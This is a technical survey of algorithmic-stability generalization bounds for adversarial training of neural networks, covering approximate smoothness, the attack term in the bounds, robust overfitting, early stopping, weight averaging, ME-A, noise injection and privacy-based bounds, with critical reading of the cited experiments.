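The robust loss can have kinks even if the ordinary loss is smooth, because the attacker's best perturbation can jump when the weights barely move. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write out a simple case, a linear classifier with the logistic loss under an ℓ∞ attack:

robust loss = ln( 1 + exp( −y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁ ) )

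The norm ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Take a single input x = 1 with label +1 and a radius of 0.1. If w is slightly positive, the attacker lowers the score by moving x to 0.9, and the slope of the loss is about −0.45. If w is slightly negative, the attacker moves x to 1.1, and the slope is about −0.55. Because the slope jumps by 0.1 at w = 0, the two slopes differ by about 0.1 however close together the two weights are.

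The jump is small because the attacker can move x by only 0.1 in either direction. Xiao and colleagues use this fact for losses in general. They assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most β per unit of change in the weights, and by at most L_z per unit of change in the input. Let z₁ be the worst perturbed version of an example for weights w₁, and z₂ the worst one for weights w₂. The gradient of the robust loss h at w₁ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at w₁ and z₁. We can get from there to w₂ and z₂ in two moves:

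- Changing the weights from w₁ to w₂ while keeping z₁ changes the gradient by at most β‖w₁ − w₂‖.
- Changing the input from z₁ to z₂ changes it by at most L_z‖z₁ − z₂‖. Both inputs lie within ε of the original example, so this is at most 2L_zε.

Together,

‖∇h(w₁) − ∇h(w₂)‖ ≤ β‖w₁ − w₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε

Xiao and colleagues call this property η-approximate smoothness. In the example with one input, L_z is 1/2 at w = 0, so η is 0.1, the size of the jump. At ε = 0 the property becomes ordinary smoothness. Every loss with Lipschitz constant L has the property with η = 2L, because two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L.

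### From a single step to the gap

Suppose the robust loss is convex in the weights and α is at most 1/β. If the two runs' gradients on a shared example differ by η or less, the step adds at most αη to their distance. If the gradients differ by more, convexity and approximate smoothness force them to pull the runs together, which makes up for the excess. The limit is αη in both cases. With probability 1/n the step uses the replaced example instead and adds at most 2αL. If δ_t is the distance after t steps,

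E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[δ_t] + (1 − 1/n)·α_tη + (1/n)·2α_tL ≤ E[δ_t] + (η + 2L/n)·α_t

The distance starts at zero. Summing over all steps and multiplying by L gives the main result of Xiao and colleagues:

gap ≤ L · (η + 2L/n) · Σα_t

The part with 2L/n, which we call the "sampling term", is Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training. The other part, Lη·Σα_t, is new, and we call it the "attack term".

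PGD only approximates the worst-case perturbation. If its perturbation can lie up to Δε from the exact one, ε + Δε replaces ε in the bound. Weak attacks during training therefore give a larger bound, but since Δε is at most 2ε, the attack term can at most triple.

The condition α ≤ 1/β is demanding, since the usual starting step size of 0.1 requires β to be at most 10. Feng and Paudice tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while they trained neural networks adversarially with full-batch gradient descent. They held the perturbations fixed when computing the Hessian, so the sharpness reflects β and leaves out the jumps in η. The sharpness rose at first, then fell, with oscillations, to well below 2/α, whereas in ordinary training it tends to stay around 2/α. The condition is therefore more plausible late in adversarial training than in ordinary training. But β has to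 cover all the weights the two runs might pass through, including the early ones.

### The factors in the bound

The bound depends on the step size and the number of steps only through the sum of the step sizes, Σα_t. A thousand steps of size 0.1 and ten thousand of size 0.01 both give a sum of 100. The perturbation radius ε and L_z, the sensitivity of the weight gradient to the input, both multiply the attack term. L_z depends on the loss function, the architecture and the data, and Xiao and colleagues suggest lowering it with smoother activation functions such as SiLU.

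The attack term is usually much larger than the sampling term. The usual schedule for CIFAR-10 has a step size of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50. At 391 steps per epoch, Σα_t is about 4,125. With L = 1 and η = 0.01, chosen only for illustration because nobody knows the true constants for a deep network, the sampling term is 0.165 and the attack term is 41. The two are equal only at η = 2L/n, which is 0.00004 here.

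In this bound, more data shrinks the sampling term but not the attack term. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which changes the training algorithm to remove the attack term, concludes that robust test error would keep rising with the number of steps even with unlimited data. This is a stronger conclusion than the argument supports. The two runs are identical until they use the replaced example, and if each step uses one example, the chance that they use it within T steps is at most T/n. Including this chance multiplies the attack term by T/n when T is smaller than n, as in the bounds of Bassily and colleagues on the expected distance. The attack term then also goes to zero as n grows with T fixed.

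That correction does not help when training makes many passes over the data, and the bound then fits the evidence on the effect of extra data poorly. At a fixed step size and number of epochs, more data means more steps, so the attack term rises, even though extra data is among the best remedies for robust overfitting.

The formula includes neither the batch size b nor gradient noise. The theorem assumes one example per step, but the argument also works for batches. A batch is b times as likely to contain the replaced example, but that example has only 1/b of the influence on the step, so the two effects cancel. Shared examples still add at most αη per step, because averaging cannot make the gradients differ by more than they do individually. At a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer steps and so a smaller bound. If practitioners increase the step size in proportion to b, as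 they often do, the bound stays the same.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) point out in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound also ignores where training starts and how hard the data are. Their version includes both but keeps the attack term. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers groups of agents that train together, each on its own data, and ε and the sum of the step sizes again determine the bound.

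### Non-convex and strongly convex losses

Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which a step on a shared example can also magnify the distance that already exists. The limit for one step becomes

new distance ≤ (1 + αβ) · old distance + αη

With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the factor is 1.1 per step, or about 13,800 after a hundred steps. No useful bound survives this at a constant step size. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink at least as fast as c/t for some constant c, and Xiao and colleagues do the same. With c = 1/β, the factors 1 + 1/t multiply to about T, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a loss between 0 and B,

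gap ≤ ( βB + (2L² + Lηn)·T ) / ( β(n − 1) )

For large n this is close to (L/β)·(η + 2L/n)·T, which has the same two terms as the convex bound. Zhang and colleagues use approximate smoothness in the same way, with step sizes of at most c/t.

The non-convex theorem doesn't cover normal adversarial training because it requires too small a step size. Even with β = 1, the step size must be below 0.0026 by the end of the first epoch, but the usual schedule keeps it at 0.1 for another 99 epochs. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that convexity makes no major difference holds for the form of the bound, but the condition on the step size is far stricter without convexity.

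A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some γ > 0 in every direction. Each shared step then shrinks the existing distance by the factor 1 − αγ before adding its αη. The shrinking and the adding balance at a distance of (η + 2L/n)/γ, so

gap ≤ (L/γ) · (η + 2L/n)

The bound for strongly convex losses contains neither the step size nor the number of steps, so it would allow a robust generalization gap that is larger than the ordinary one but does not keep growing. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero at every step, makes a convex loss strongly convex. If the loss were convex, the weight decay of 0.0005 that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments would make the bound level off at 2,000·L·(η + 2L/n), about half the value that the plain convex bound reaches on the usual schedule. Since robust overfitting occurs despite weight decay, non-convexity may matter more than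 the similar formulas suggest.

### How tight the bound is

Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some convex, η-approximately smooth losses, the distance between the two runs grows at least in proportion to

ηα√T + LαT/n

The loss in the proof, adapted from Bassily and colleagues, is η times the largest of many coordinates, or zero if all the coordinates are below a tiny threshold. Both runs start at zero. On one dataset, the run stays there because the gradient is zero. The other dataset contains one example that pushes all the coordinates slightly above the threshold. Each later step lowers the largest coordinate by about αη, leaving a different coordinate as the largest. After T steps, the run has moved that far in each of T perpendicular directions, a total distance of about αη√T.

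The construction needs at least as many weights as steps, which large networks have. It also needs the weights to start at exactly zero, and Bassily and colleagues note that it would fail with random initialization. The lower bound covers approximately smooth convex functions as a class, but Xiao and colleagues do not show that adversarial training of any particular model produces such a function.

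It is also a lower bound on the distance between weights, not on the gap. The two models in the example have weights that are far apart but almost the same loss on both kinds of example, so there is hardly any gap. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) finds a clear difference between stability and generalization error for gradient descent with rounded weights. According to the paper, nobody has shown the same for convex losses with kinks, because there are no tight bounds on their generalization error.

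The upper bound grows with T and the lower bound only with √T. For convex losses the difference comes from the proof of the upper bound, which treats every shared step as if it pushed the runs apart in the same direction. The lemma that Xiao and colleagues use for convex losses rules this out. Let D be the distance before a shared step and s the length of the difference between the two gradients. By the lemma, the pull that brings the runs together (the inner product of the gradient difference and the weight difference) is at least (s − η)²/β when s exceeds η, and it is never negative. For α ≤ 1/β, expanding the square gives

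new D² ≤ D² + α²·( s² − 2·max(0, s − η)² ) ≤ D² + 2α²η²

since the expression in brackets is largest at s = 2η. Shared steps thus add a fixed amount to the squared distance, as in the proof of Bassily and colleagues, but with η in place of L. Adding the effect of the replaced example gives

gap ≤ L · ( √2·η·√(Σα_t²) + (2L/n)·Σα_t )

For a constant step size, the attack term now grows with √T, as the lower bound does. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and the usual schedule, the term drops from 41 to 0.28. Convex theory therefore does not predict growth in proportion to ε·T, even in the worst case. The question remains open for non-convex losses.

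### Early stopping, cyclic step sizes and weight averaging

Since a small gap helps only if the training loss is low too, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far the training loss is from its minimum. For a constant step size and convex losses, the robust test loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

LηTα + 2L²Tα/n + D₀²/(Tα) + L²α

where D₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The attack and sampling terms grow with T, while the third term shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

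T* = D₀ / ( α·√(Lη + 2L²/n) )

This is the proposed explanation of robust overfitting and of why early stopping helps. With L = 1, D₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the best stopping time in ordinary training is about 15,800 steps, or 40 epochs. With η = 0.01 it is about 1,000 steps, or less than three epochs. The formula predicts that the best stopping time gets earlier as the radius grows and doubles when the step size is halved. However, T* minimizes an upper bound, so the test loss may reach its minimum at a quite different time.

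A cyclic schedule raises the step size linearly from zero to a peak and then lowers it back to zero. With a peak of 2α, the average step size is α, so the bound is the same as for a constant step size of α over the same number of steps. Under this bound, cyclic schedules improve stability only because they usually need fewer steps, so Xiao and colleagues describe them as another form of early stopping.

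Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the mean of the weights over the course of training. A displacement halfway through training affects only the second half of the weights in the average, so it contributes half its size. With a constant step size, averaging over the whole run halves the bound on the generalization gap and leaves the bound on the training loss unchanged. Hardt and colleagues found the same factor for ordinary training.

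Averaging checkpoints lowers the bound less on the usual step-size schedule, because the large steps come first and their displacements remain in most of the averaged checkpoints. Averaging over all 200 epochs lowers the bound by 27%, but averaging only the epochs after the first step-size cut lowers it by less than 2%. If averaging late checkpoints substantially reduces robust overfitting, the reason must be something the bound does not capture, perhaps the flatness of the region around the average.

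### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PGD under an ℓ∞ limit. On the usual schedule, robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100 while robust training accuracy kept rising. On ImageNet they continued training an already robust 50-layer network for 50 epochs and again saw robust overfitting. They present the results as curves, but the measurements of Rice and colleagues on the same four datasets give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

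To match the theory more closely, Xiao and colleagues also trained with a constant step size of 0.01 at radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (out of 255) on the three smaller datasets. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as expected from the attack term. The decline was roughly proportional to T at a radius of 2 and closer to √T at large radii.

This only loosely supports the role of the radius, because the experiment tracks robust test accuracy rather than the gap, and a larger radius makes both the training task and the test harder. Any theory in which harder tasks lead to more overfitting would predict the same order. The bound is distinctive in that ε and Σα_t act through their product, so doubling the radius has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. The change in the shape of the decline, from nearly linear to nearly √T, counts against this simple rule.

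The best evidence for the effect of step size comes from ordinary training. Hardt and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at several constant step sizes, without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between test and training error. But they compared the runs after the same number of epochs, so the runs with smaller steps had also made less progress on the training data.

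They also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example and measured the distance between the weights. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, although the non-convex theory allows exponential growth at a constant step size. The distance and the gap tended to rise together. The distance grew faster when the differing example came at the very start of training, most clearly on ImageNet. These results support the approach of comparing two runs and show how pessimistic the formulas are.

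### The bound on the usual schedule

The usual schedule allows a sharper test, because the step size changes by a factor of 100 during training. Measured in epochs times step size, the bound accumulates as follows:

| Epochs | Step size | Contribution | Share of the bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 10 | 94.8% |
| 101–150 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 151–200 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 100% |

About 95% of the bound accumulates before the first step-size cut. But in the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error was lowest shortly after that cut and rose from then on, so nearly all the robust overfitting happened while the bound grew by about 5%. The smaller bound for convex losses fits even worse, because its attack term depends on the squares of the step sizes and reaches 99.7% of its final value by epoch 100.

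Robust test accuracy declined in the runs at a constant step size of 0.01, where the step sizes, counted once per epoch, total only 2 over 200 epochs. The usual schedule reaches that total after 20 epochs, and its robust test accuracy was still improving at a total of 10. Σα_t therefore can't be what determines when robust overfitting starts. The bound supports taking small steps and cutting the step size early, whereas an analysis based on gradient noise leads to the opposite recommendation.

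An upper bound only limits the gap, so a gap that stays small for 100 epochs and then widens is consistent with a limit that was high all along. No experiment described here refutes the theorem. But Xiao and colleagues offer the growth of the attack term as a possible explanation of robust overfitting, and the timing of that growth matters to the explanation.

A better defense is that L and L_z are the largest values over all possible weights, while the local values may change during training. If only the jump η grew after the first cut in step size, it would have to become about 18 times as large for the last 100 epochs to contribute half of the bound. A change in L would have a much stronger effect, because L multiplies the whole distance between the two runs. While the step size is large, two models with quite different weights may have similar losses. After the cut, each may fit its own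 training examples closely, so that the existing difference in weights starts to affect the loss. If the local value of L doubled at that point, the gap could double with hardly any further movement of the weights.

This would save the stability argument, but the change in L, which the theorem treats as a constant, would then explain robust overfitting. Experimenters could test this defense by adversarially training pairs of networks on datasets that differ in one example, as Hardt and colleagues did for ordinary training. If it is right, the distance between the two networks' weights should barely change after the first step-size cut, while the difference between their losses should grow sharply.

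## Stability bounds for modified training and weaker assumptions

Later papers try to remove or better explain the attack term, which comes from jumps in the attacker's best perturbation. Some assume the perturbation varies smoothly, and others change the attack or how training updates the weights.

### Attacks that follow the weights smoothly

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) assumes that the inner problem is strongly concave. In adversarial training, this would mean that the loss, as a function of the perturbation, curves downward by at least some μ > 0 in every direction and so has a single peak. If the weights move by a distance d, the slope of the loss with respect to the perturbation changes by at most βd, so the peak moves by at most κd, where κ = β/μ. With κ = 10, moving the weights by 0.01 moves the peak by at most 0.1. The robust loss is then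 smooth, and the attack term disappears.

For non-convex losses and a step size of c/t at step t, their bound grows as

T^(A/(1+A)) / n

If the attacker finds the exact maximum at every step, A = βc(1 + κ/2). If the attacker takes one gradient step simultaneously with each weight update, A = βc(1 + r), where r² is the attacker's step size divided by the step size for the weights. With βc = 0.1, κ = 10, equal step sizes and 78,000 steps, the term that is a power of T equals about 68 for the exact attack and 6.5 for simultaneous updates.

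Farnia and Ozdaglar tested this on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With one maximization step per minimization step, training and test losses stayed close. With 100 maximization steps at five times the learning rate, a clear gap opened after about 30,000 iterations. But simultaneous updates do not always keep the gap small. On a simple objective that is linear in each player's variables, they produced a gap that grew exponentially for 15,000 iterations, as the theory predicts.

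It is doubtful how much of this carries over to adversarial training. The analysis has one maximizing variable shared by all examples, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Strong concavity also fails in the simplest case, a linear classifier with logistic loss. This loss is convex in the perturbation, so the worst perturbation jumps from one edge of the allowed range to the other when a weight changes sign. A strong enough quadratic penalty on the perturbation would restore concavity but also change the attack.

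Cheng, Fu and Farnia apply the comparison to adversarial training itself in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024). Free adversarial training uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights, so it takes much less compute than PGD training. Their bounds suggest that it may have a smaller generalization gap than training that fully optimizes the perturbation at every step. But the gap could also shrink because a perturbation that lags behind the weights is a weaker attack.

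### How much the attack amplifies small differences

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) does not assume concavity. It defines the expansiveness q of an attack, which measures how far the attacked image moves when the weights change. q is the largest ratio of the distance between the two attacked images to the distance between the weights, over all pairs of weight vectors more than c apart.

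In the earlier example with one input, the attacker moves x = 1 to 0.9 for a weight of 0.01 and to 1.1 for a weight of −0.01. The attacked inputs differ by 0.2 and the weights by 0.02, so the ratio is 10. For weights of 0.0001 and −0.0001 it is 1,000, and without the cutoff c it could grow without limit. With the cutoff, q is at most 2ε√d/c, because two attacked versions of an image are never more than 2ε√d apart. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, this bound is 3.48/c.

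Now consider two training runs whose weights are a distance D apart. On a shared example, their gradients differ by at most βD + L_zqD. This is the approximate-smoothness bound with qD in place of 2ε as the largest distance between the attacked images. One step therefore gives

new distance ≤ (1 + αβ + αL_zq) · D

For α ≤ 1/β, adding the effect of the replaced example and summing over all steps gives

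expected final distance ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + L_zq/β)^t, with t running from 0 to T

The whole expression is proportional to 1/n, because the attack now only magnifies differences caused by the replaced example. The bound also depends on which attack the training uses. Tian and Mao point out that approximate smoothness doesn't capture this difference, since every attack with the same radius has the same η.

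However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with q = 0, it doubles at every step, and with L = β = 1 and 50,000 examples it exceeds 1 after 14 steps. Part of this growth comes from rounding αβ up to 1, but even without the rounding, the bound exceeds 1 after about 107 steps at α = 0.1, which is less than a third of an epoch. For convex losses, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, so the bound grows only linearly when q = 0. For strongly convex losses, it stops growing if q is small enough.

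The factor 1/n also does not guarantee a small bound, because the bound includes q raised to the power T. In the proof, c is the smallest nonzero distance that ever occurs between the two runs, and a tiny c allows an enormous q if the attack jumps.

#### The sign function

PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. Suppose we replace the sign by a function with Lipschitz constant g. If the input gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the weights or the input, K attack steps of size a give

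q ≤ (1 + ag)^K − 1

A larger attack step size, more attack steps and a more abrupt function all loosen the bound. The function tanh(γx) is a smooth version of the sign function, with g = γ. For ten attack steps of size 2/255, the limit on q is 1.1 at γ = 10 and about 326 at γ = 100. The sign function itself has no finite g, so only the limit 2ε√d/c applies.

Tian and Mao trained networks with tanh in place of the sign function, for values of γ from 1 to 100,000. They used 18-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a wide 34-layer one for CIFAR-100, with a radius of 8/255 and the usual 200-epoch schedule. As γ fell, the gap between training and test error narrowed on clean images, under the tanh attack and under ordinary PGD. Test error under the tanh attack rose after the first step-size cut at γ = 100,000, as in robust overfitting, but not at γ = 10. Using the raw gradient instead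 of its sign also kept the gap small.

Tian and Mao conclude that the sign function is an important cause of robust overfitting. But a smaller γ also weakens the attack, because tanh(γx) is close to γx for small gradients. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.001, the attack with γ = 10 moves that pixel by 1% of a full step, and ten steps move it only 0.2/255, when 8/255 is allowed. Lowering γ may therefore work much like lowering the perturbation radius. The results also fit this explanation, since networks trained with small γ often misclassified even their own training images under ordinary PGD.

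A second experiment used attacks that rescale the gradient so that each step moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length in the ℓp norm. With p = ∞ the step uses the sign of the gradient, with p = 2 it uses the gradient divided by its length, and with p = 1 it changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. Tian and Mao adjusted the step sizes so that the sets of allowed steps had equal volume. The gap on CIFAR-10 was small at p = 1, tended to grow with p, and exceeded 30 points for nearly all values of p from 1.3 upward.

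They attribute the trend to a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of each attack's update, which increases with p. But at p = 1 the true constant is infinite, because the attack switches to a different pixel whenever another gradient becomes the largest. By this measure p = 1 should be among the worst attacks, yet it generalizes best. A simpler explanation is that the attack at p = 1 is weak, since ten steps can change at most ten of the 3,072 color values. The attack at p = 2, which has no sign function and is much stronger, produced overfitting.

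The experiments show that the attack's update rule matters a lot, but they don't separate the effect of its smoothness from the effect of its strength. A fairer test would compare a smooth attack with a sign-based attack that raises the training loss by the same amount.

#### The attack used for testing

Tian and Mao allow the test attack to differ from the training attack. When the test attack is ordinary PGD, their bound approaches 2ε√d times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input as n grows, and no longer goes to zero. They interpret this as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty.

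For an exact worst-case attack, the constant is an artifact of the proof, which assumes that the loss may change a lot whenever the attacked image does. The worst-case loss doesn't jump when the best perturbation does, because the old and new perturbations are equally harmful at that point. It has the same Lipschitz constant L in the weights as the ordinary loss. With PGD, the loss can jump only by as much as the attack falls short of the true maximum. For a strong test attack, this shortfall is probably far below the constant in the bound.

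### Injecting noise

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) proves upper and lower bounds on stability and argues that kinks in the robust loss make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. It considers injecting noise during training as a remedy.

An example with one weight shows why noise can help. Suppose the slope of the loss jumps by 0.1 at zero, and two runs have weights 0.001 apart on either side of it. Without noise, their gradients differ by 0.1. If we add the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.01, to both weights before computing the gradients, the probability that the kink lies between the noisy weights is at most 4%, so the expected difference is at most 0.004. Halving the distance between the weights halves this bound, so the expected gradient difference is at most proportional to the distance, as it is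 for a smooth loss.

The noise has to be large compared with the distance between the runs, and in a large network, adding noise to millions of weights may raise the training loss. PAC-Bayes bounds involve the same trade-off, although here the noise acts during training.

### Pulling the weights toward an average

In their 2024 paper on uniformly stable algorithms, Xiao and colleagues leave the attack alone and change how training updates the weights. The method is called ME-A, after the Moreau envelope, a standard tool for smoothing functions with kinks. It keeps a second set of weights u, the center, and adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the robust loss h. With stochastic gradient descent, it works as follows:

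1. Attack a batch of training images using the current weights w.
2. Update w ← w − α·(∇h(w) + p(w − u)), where the second part pulls w toward u.
3. Repeat these two steps N times with u fixed.
4. Update u ← τu + (1 − τ)w, where τ is at least 0 and below 1.
5. Return to the first step, and at the end of training use u as the model.

Suppose for now that the robust loss is convex and the inner loop finds the exact minimum. Replacing one training example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2L/n. The penalty makes the objective curve upward by at least p in every direction, so its minimum moves by at most 2L/(np). Kinks don't matter here, because the argument compares two minima and never follows the individual steps. Each update of u passes on a fraction 1 − τ of this displacement. After R rounds with constant τ,

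gap ≤ L · (1 − τ)R · ( 2L/(np) + 2e )

where e is the distance by which the inner loop misses its minimum. If e is zero, the bound is proportional to 1/n and doesn't contain ε.

The error e must shrink as fast as 1/(pn) to preserve this rate. Stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of n² steps for that, as many as in the small-step remedy of Bassily and colleagues. After a realistic number of steps, 2e may be much larger than 2L/(np) and need not shrink with more data, so optimization error in effect takes the place of the attack term.

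The method extends to non-convex losses if p exceeds the largest downward curvature of the loss. The rate is then T raised to a power below 1, divided by n, if the updates of u shrink over time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature condition leaves a gap between the theory and deep networks.

In a small test that matches the theory, they estimated the center of a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution using the ℓ1 distance as the loss. As the number of samples grew from 10 to 100,000, the gap quickly went to zero for ME-A but not for stochastic gradient descent. In adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy no longer declined late in training with ME-A. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The extra data are images without human labels.

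| Training loss | Extra data | Gradient descent | ME-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | no | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| PGD training | yes | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | no | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| TRADES | yes | 59.45% | 62.76% |

ME-A adds less than one point to PGD training and about three to TRADES, while extra data adds between seven and eight. Using both gives about the sum of the two gains. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for separate attack and sampling terms.

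Other comparisons in the paper suggest that most of the improvement comes from averaging. In the experiments τ was (t − 1)/t, which makes u the plain average of the weights from all rounds so far. Ordinary weight averaging, which has no pull toward u, reaches a similar robust accuracy. Setting τ = 0, which keeps the pull but removes the averaging, gives a result close to that of plain gradient descent. The theory for non-convex losses does not cover τ = 0, so the poor result there doesn't contradict it. The theory also gives no guarantee for ordinary weight averaging, even though that works about as well as the paper's method.

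### The data, the number of agents and the architecture

Uniform stability considers the worst possible pair of training sets. Wang and colleagues average over training sets drawn from the data distribution instead. This lets them replace the largest possible gradient, L, with the typical length of a gradient during training. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, their bound is

gap ≤ (2σL/n + Lη)·Σα_t + (4L/n)·√(Σα_t)·√( r + (βσ²/2)·Σα_t² + ηL·Σα_t )

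Here r is the robust test loss at the starting weights minus the lowest achievable robust test loss, and σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples. The bound is therefore tighter when the starting weights are already close to the lowest achievable loss and when the gradient varies little across examples.

With L = β = 1, σ = 0.1, r = 2.3 and 50,000 steps of size 0.1, the bound without an attack is 0.03, compared with 0.2 from the uniform version. But with η = 0.01, the attack term Lη·Σα_t alone is 50. Using information about the data reduces a part of the bound that was already small and does not change the attack term.

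For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature at the starting weights, so it is smaller when both the robust loss and its curvature are low there. In experiments with an 18-layer residual network, even a radius of 2/255 produced a large robust generalization gap. Wang and colleagues also poisoned the CIFAR-10 training and test images, making small changes designed to mislead training. Effective poisoning shrank the robust generalization gap on the altered data. Since poisoning changes the whole distribution, the experiment doesn't show whether starting loss, gradient variance or curvature was responsible.

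Spreading the data over several computers doesn't remove the attack term either. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* considers K agents with n examples each, which regularly average their weights with their neighbors'. For convex losses,

gap ≤ 2L · ( L_zε + L/(Kn) ) · Σα_t

Adding agents shrinks only the second part of the bound. The experiment used logistic regression with 200 inputs and ten agents with ten examples each. The gap grew with ε and with the number of steps, and it was smaller when all agents exchanged weights than when each trained alone. The bound can't account for that difference because it doesn't include which agents communicate with each other. The growth with ε is also weak evidence for the attack term, because the experiment used an ℓ2 attack, and for a linear classifier the best ℓ2 perturbation jumps only where all the weights are zero.

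The architecture may help more. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) analyzes two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and makes no assumptions about the data distribution. The analysis also covers networks that are not wide enough to behave almost like linear models in their weights.

Such networks are easier to analyze than general non-convex models because their loss is nearly convex when they are wide. With the usual scaling, the downward curvature is at most of order 1/√m for m hidden units. If that curvature is 0.01, a step of size 0.1 on a shared example multiplies an existing difference between two runs by only 1.001, which compounds to about 2.7 over a thousand steps. However, width alone doesn't prevent the attacker's perturbation from changing abruptly.

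### Privacy and gradient noise

If nobody can tell from a trained model whether a particular image was in the training set, the model can't have memorized that image. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, turn this idea into a generalization bound. They use differential privacy, which requires that replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^v, apart from a small additional probability ζ. For a loss between 0 and M, they show that

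gap ≤ M(1 − e^(−v)) + Mζe^(−v)

A small v therefore guarantees a small gap, of about Mv.

Differential privacy needs randomness, and here it comes from gradient noise. He and colleagues assume that the gradient of a random batch follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a sharp peak, centered on the gradient over the whole training set. Call its scale ω. Replacing one example moves the center by at most 2L_A/n, where L_A is the length of the largest gradient in adversarial training. For a Laplace distribution, such a shift changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(v₁), with

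v₁ = 2L_A/(nω)

For T steps with similar values of v₁, the total is approximately

v ≈ v₁ · √( 2T · ln(1/ζ) )

With ζ proportional to 1/n and T and ω fixed, the bound shrinks as √(ln n)/n.

He et al. write L_A as the largest gradient in ordinary training times a ratio called the robustified intensity. This ratio is usually above 1 and grows with the perturbation radius, so the radius affects the bound only through the size of the gradients. The step size α cancels because it multiplies the noise and the effect of the replaced example equally.

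More gradient noise lowers this privacy-based bound because the noise hides the influence of a single example. It raises the data-dependent bound of Wang and colleagues, where σ measures how far one example's gradient can differ from the average, because a larger difference gives the replaced example more influence.

Batch size appears in the privacy bound only through ω. (He and colleagues use b for the noise scale, not the batch size.) Averaging over independently drawn examples makes the noise inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so v₁ grows in proportion to that square root. At a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch also reduces the number of steps T, and √T falls by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the approximate bound doesn't depend on the batch size.

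The argument depends mostly on the assumption about noise. He and colleagues support it with histograms of ten million noise values each, measured in ordinary training, which look more like a Laplace distribution than a Gaussian one. But the privacy guarantee depends on the joint distribution over all the weights, and histograms of single values give little information about it.

The size of the noise is a problem as well. Since no gradient is longer than L_A, the squared length of the batch noise averages at most L_A²/b. Independent Laplace noise on W weights has an average squared length of 2Wω². Therefore ω is at most L_A/√(2Wb), and

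v₁ ≥ 2√(2Wb)/n

For 40 million weights, a batch size of 128 and 50,000 images, v₁ is at least 4. The bound then reaches 98% of the largest possible loss after a single step. He and colleagues present it as an advantage that their formula does not include the number of weights, but under this assumption ω depends on that number.

Their experiments trained wide 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 80,000 steps, with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and ℓ2 radii from 0 to 300/255. As the robustified intensity increased, the gap between training and test accuracy grew, and an attack that guesses from a model's confidence whether an image was in the training set became more successful. Only the radius varied within each series, so the effect of larger gradients can't be separated from other effects of a stronger attack. The batch size was always 128, so the experiments don't test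 the predicted effect of gradient noise.

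## The diffusion bound: step size over batch size, and gradient noise

At a fixed number of epochs, the stability bound grows with α/b, the ratio of step size to batch size. Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023), in *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, use a different bound to argue that a larger α/b instead improves robust generalization, because it makes training noisier.

They had compared the step size, batch size and weight decay in 13 earlier papers on adversarial training and found little agreement, so they wanted a theory to guide these choices. To prove their bound, they model training as a random process, calculate how widely the final weights are scattered, and use that spread in a PAC-Bayes bound. He, Liu and Tao had published a similar bound for ordinary training in 2019.

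### How gradient noise scatters the weights

Take a single weight w near a minimum at w = 0, where the loss is ½aw² and a is the curvature. The gradient over the whole training set is aw. A batch of b examples gives aw plus noise of variance s²/b, where s² is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Each update multiplies w by 1 − αa and adds noise of variance α²s²/b. After many updates the shrinking and the added noise balance, and the variance of w settles at about

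αs² / (2ab)

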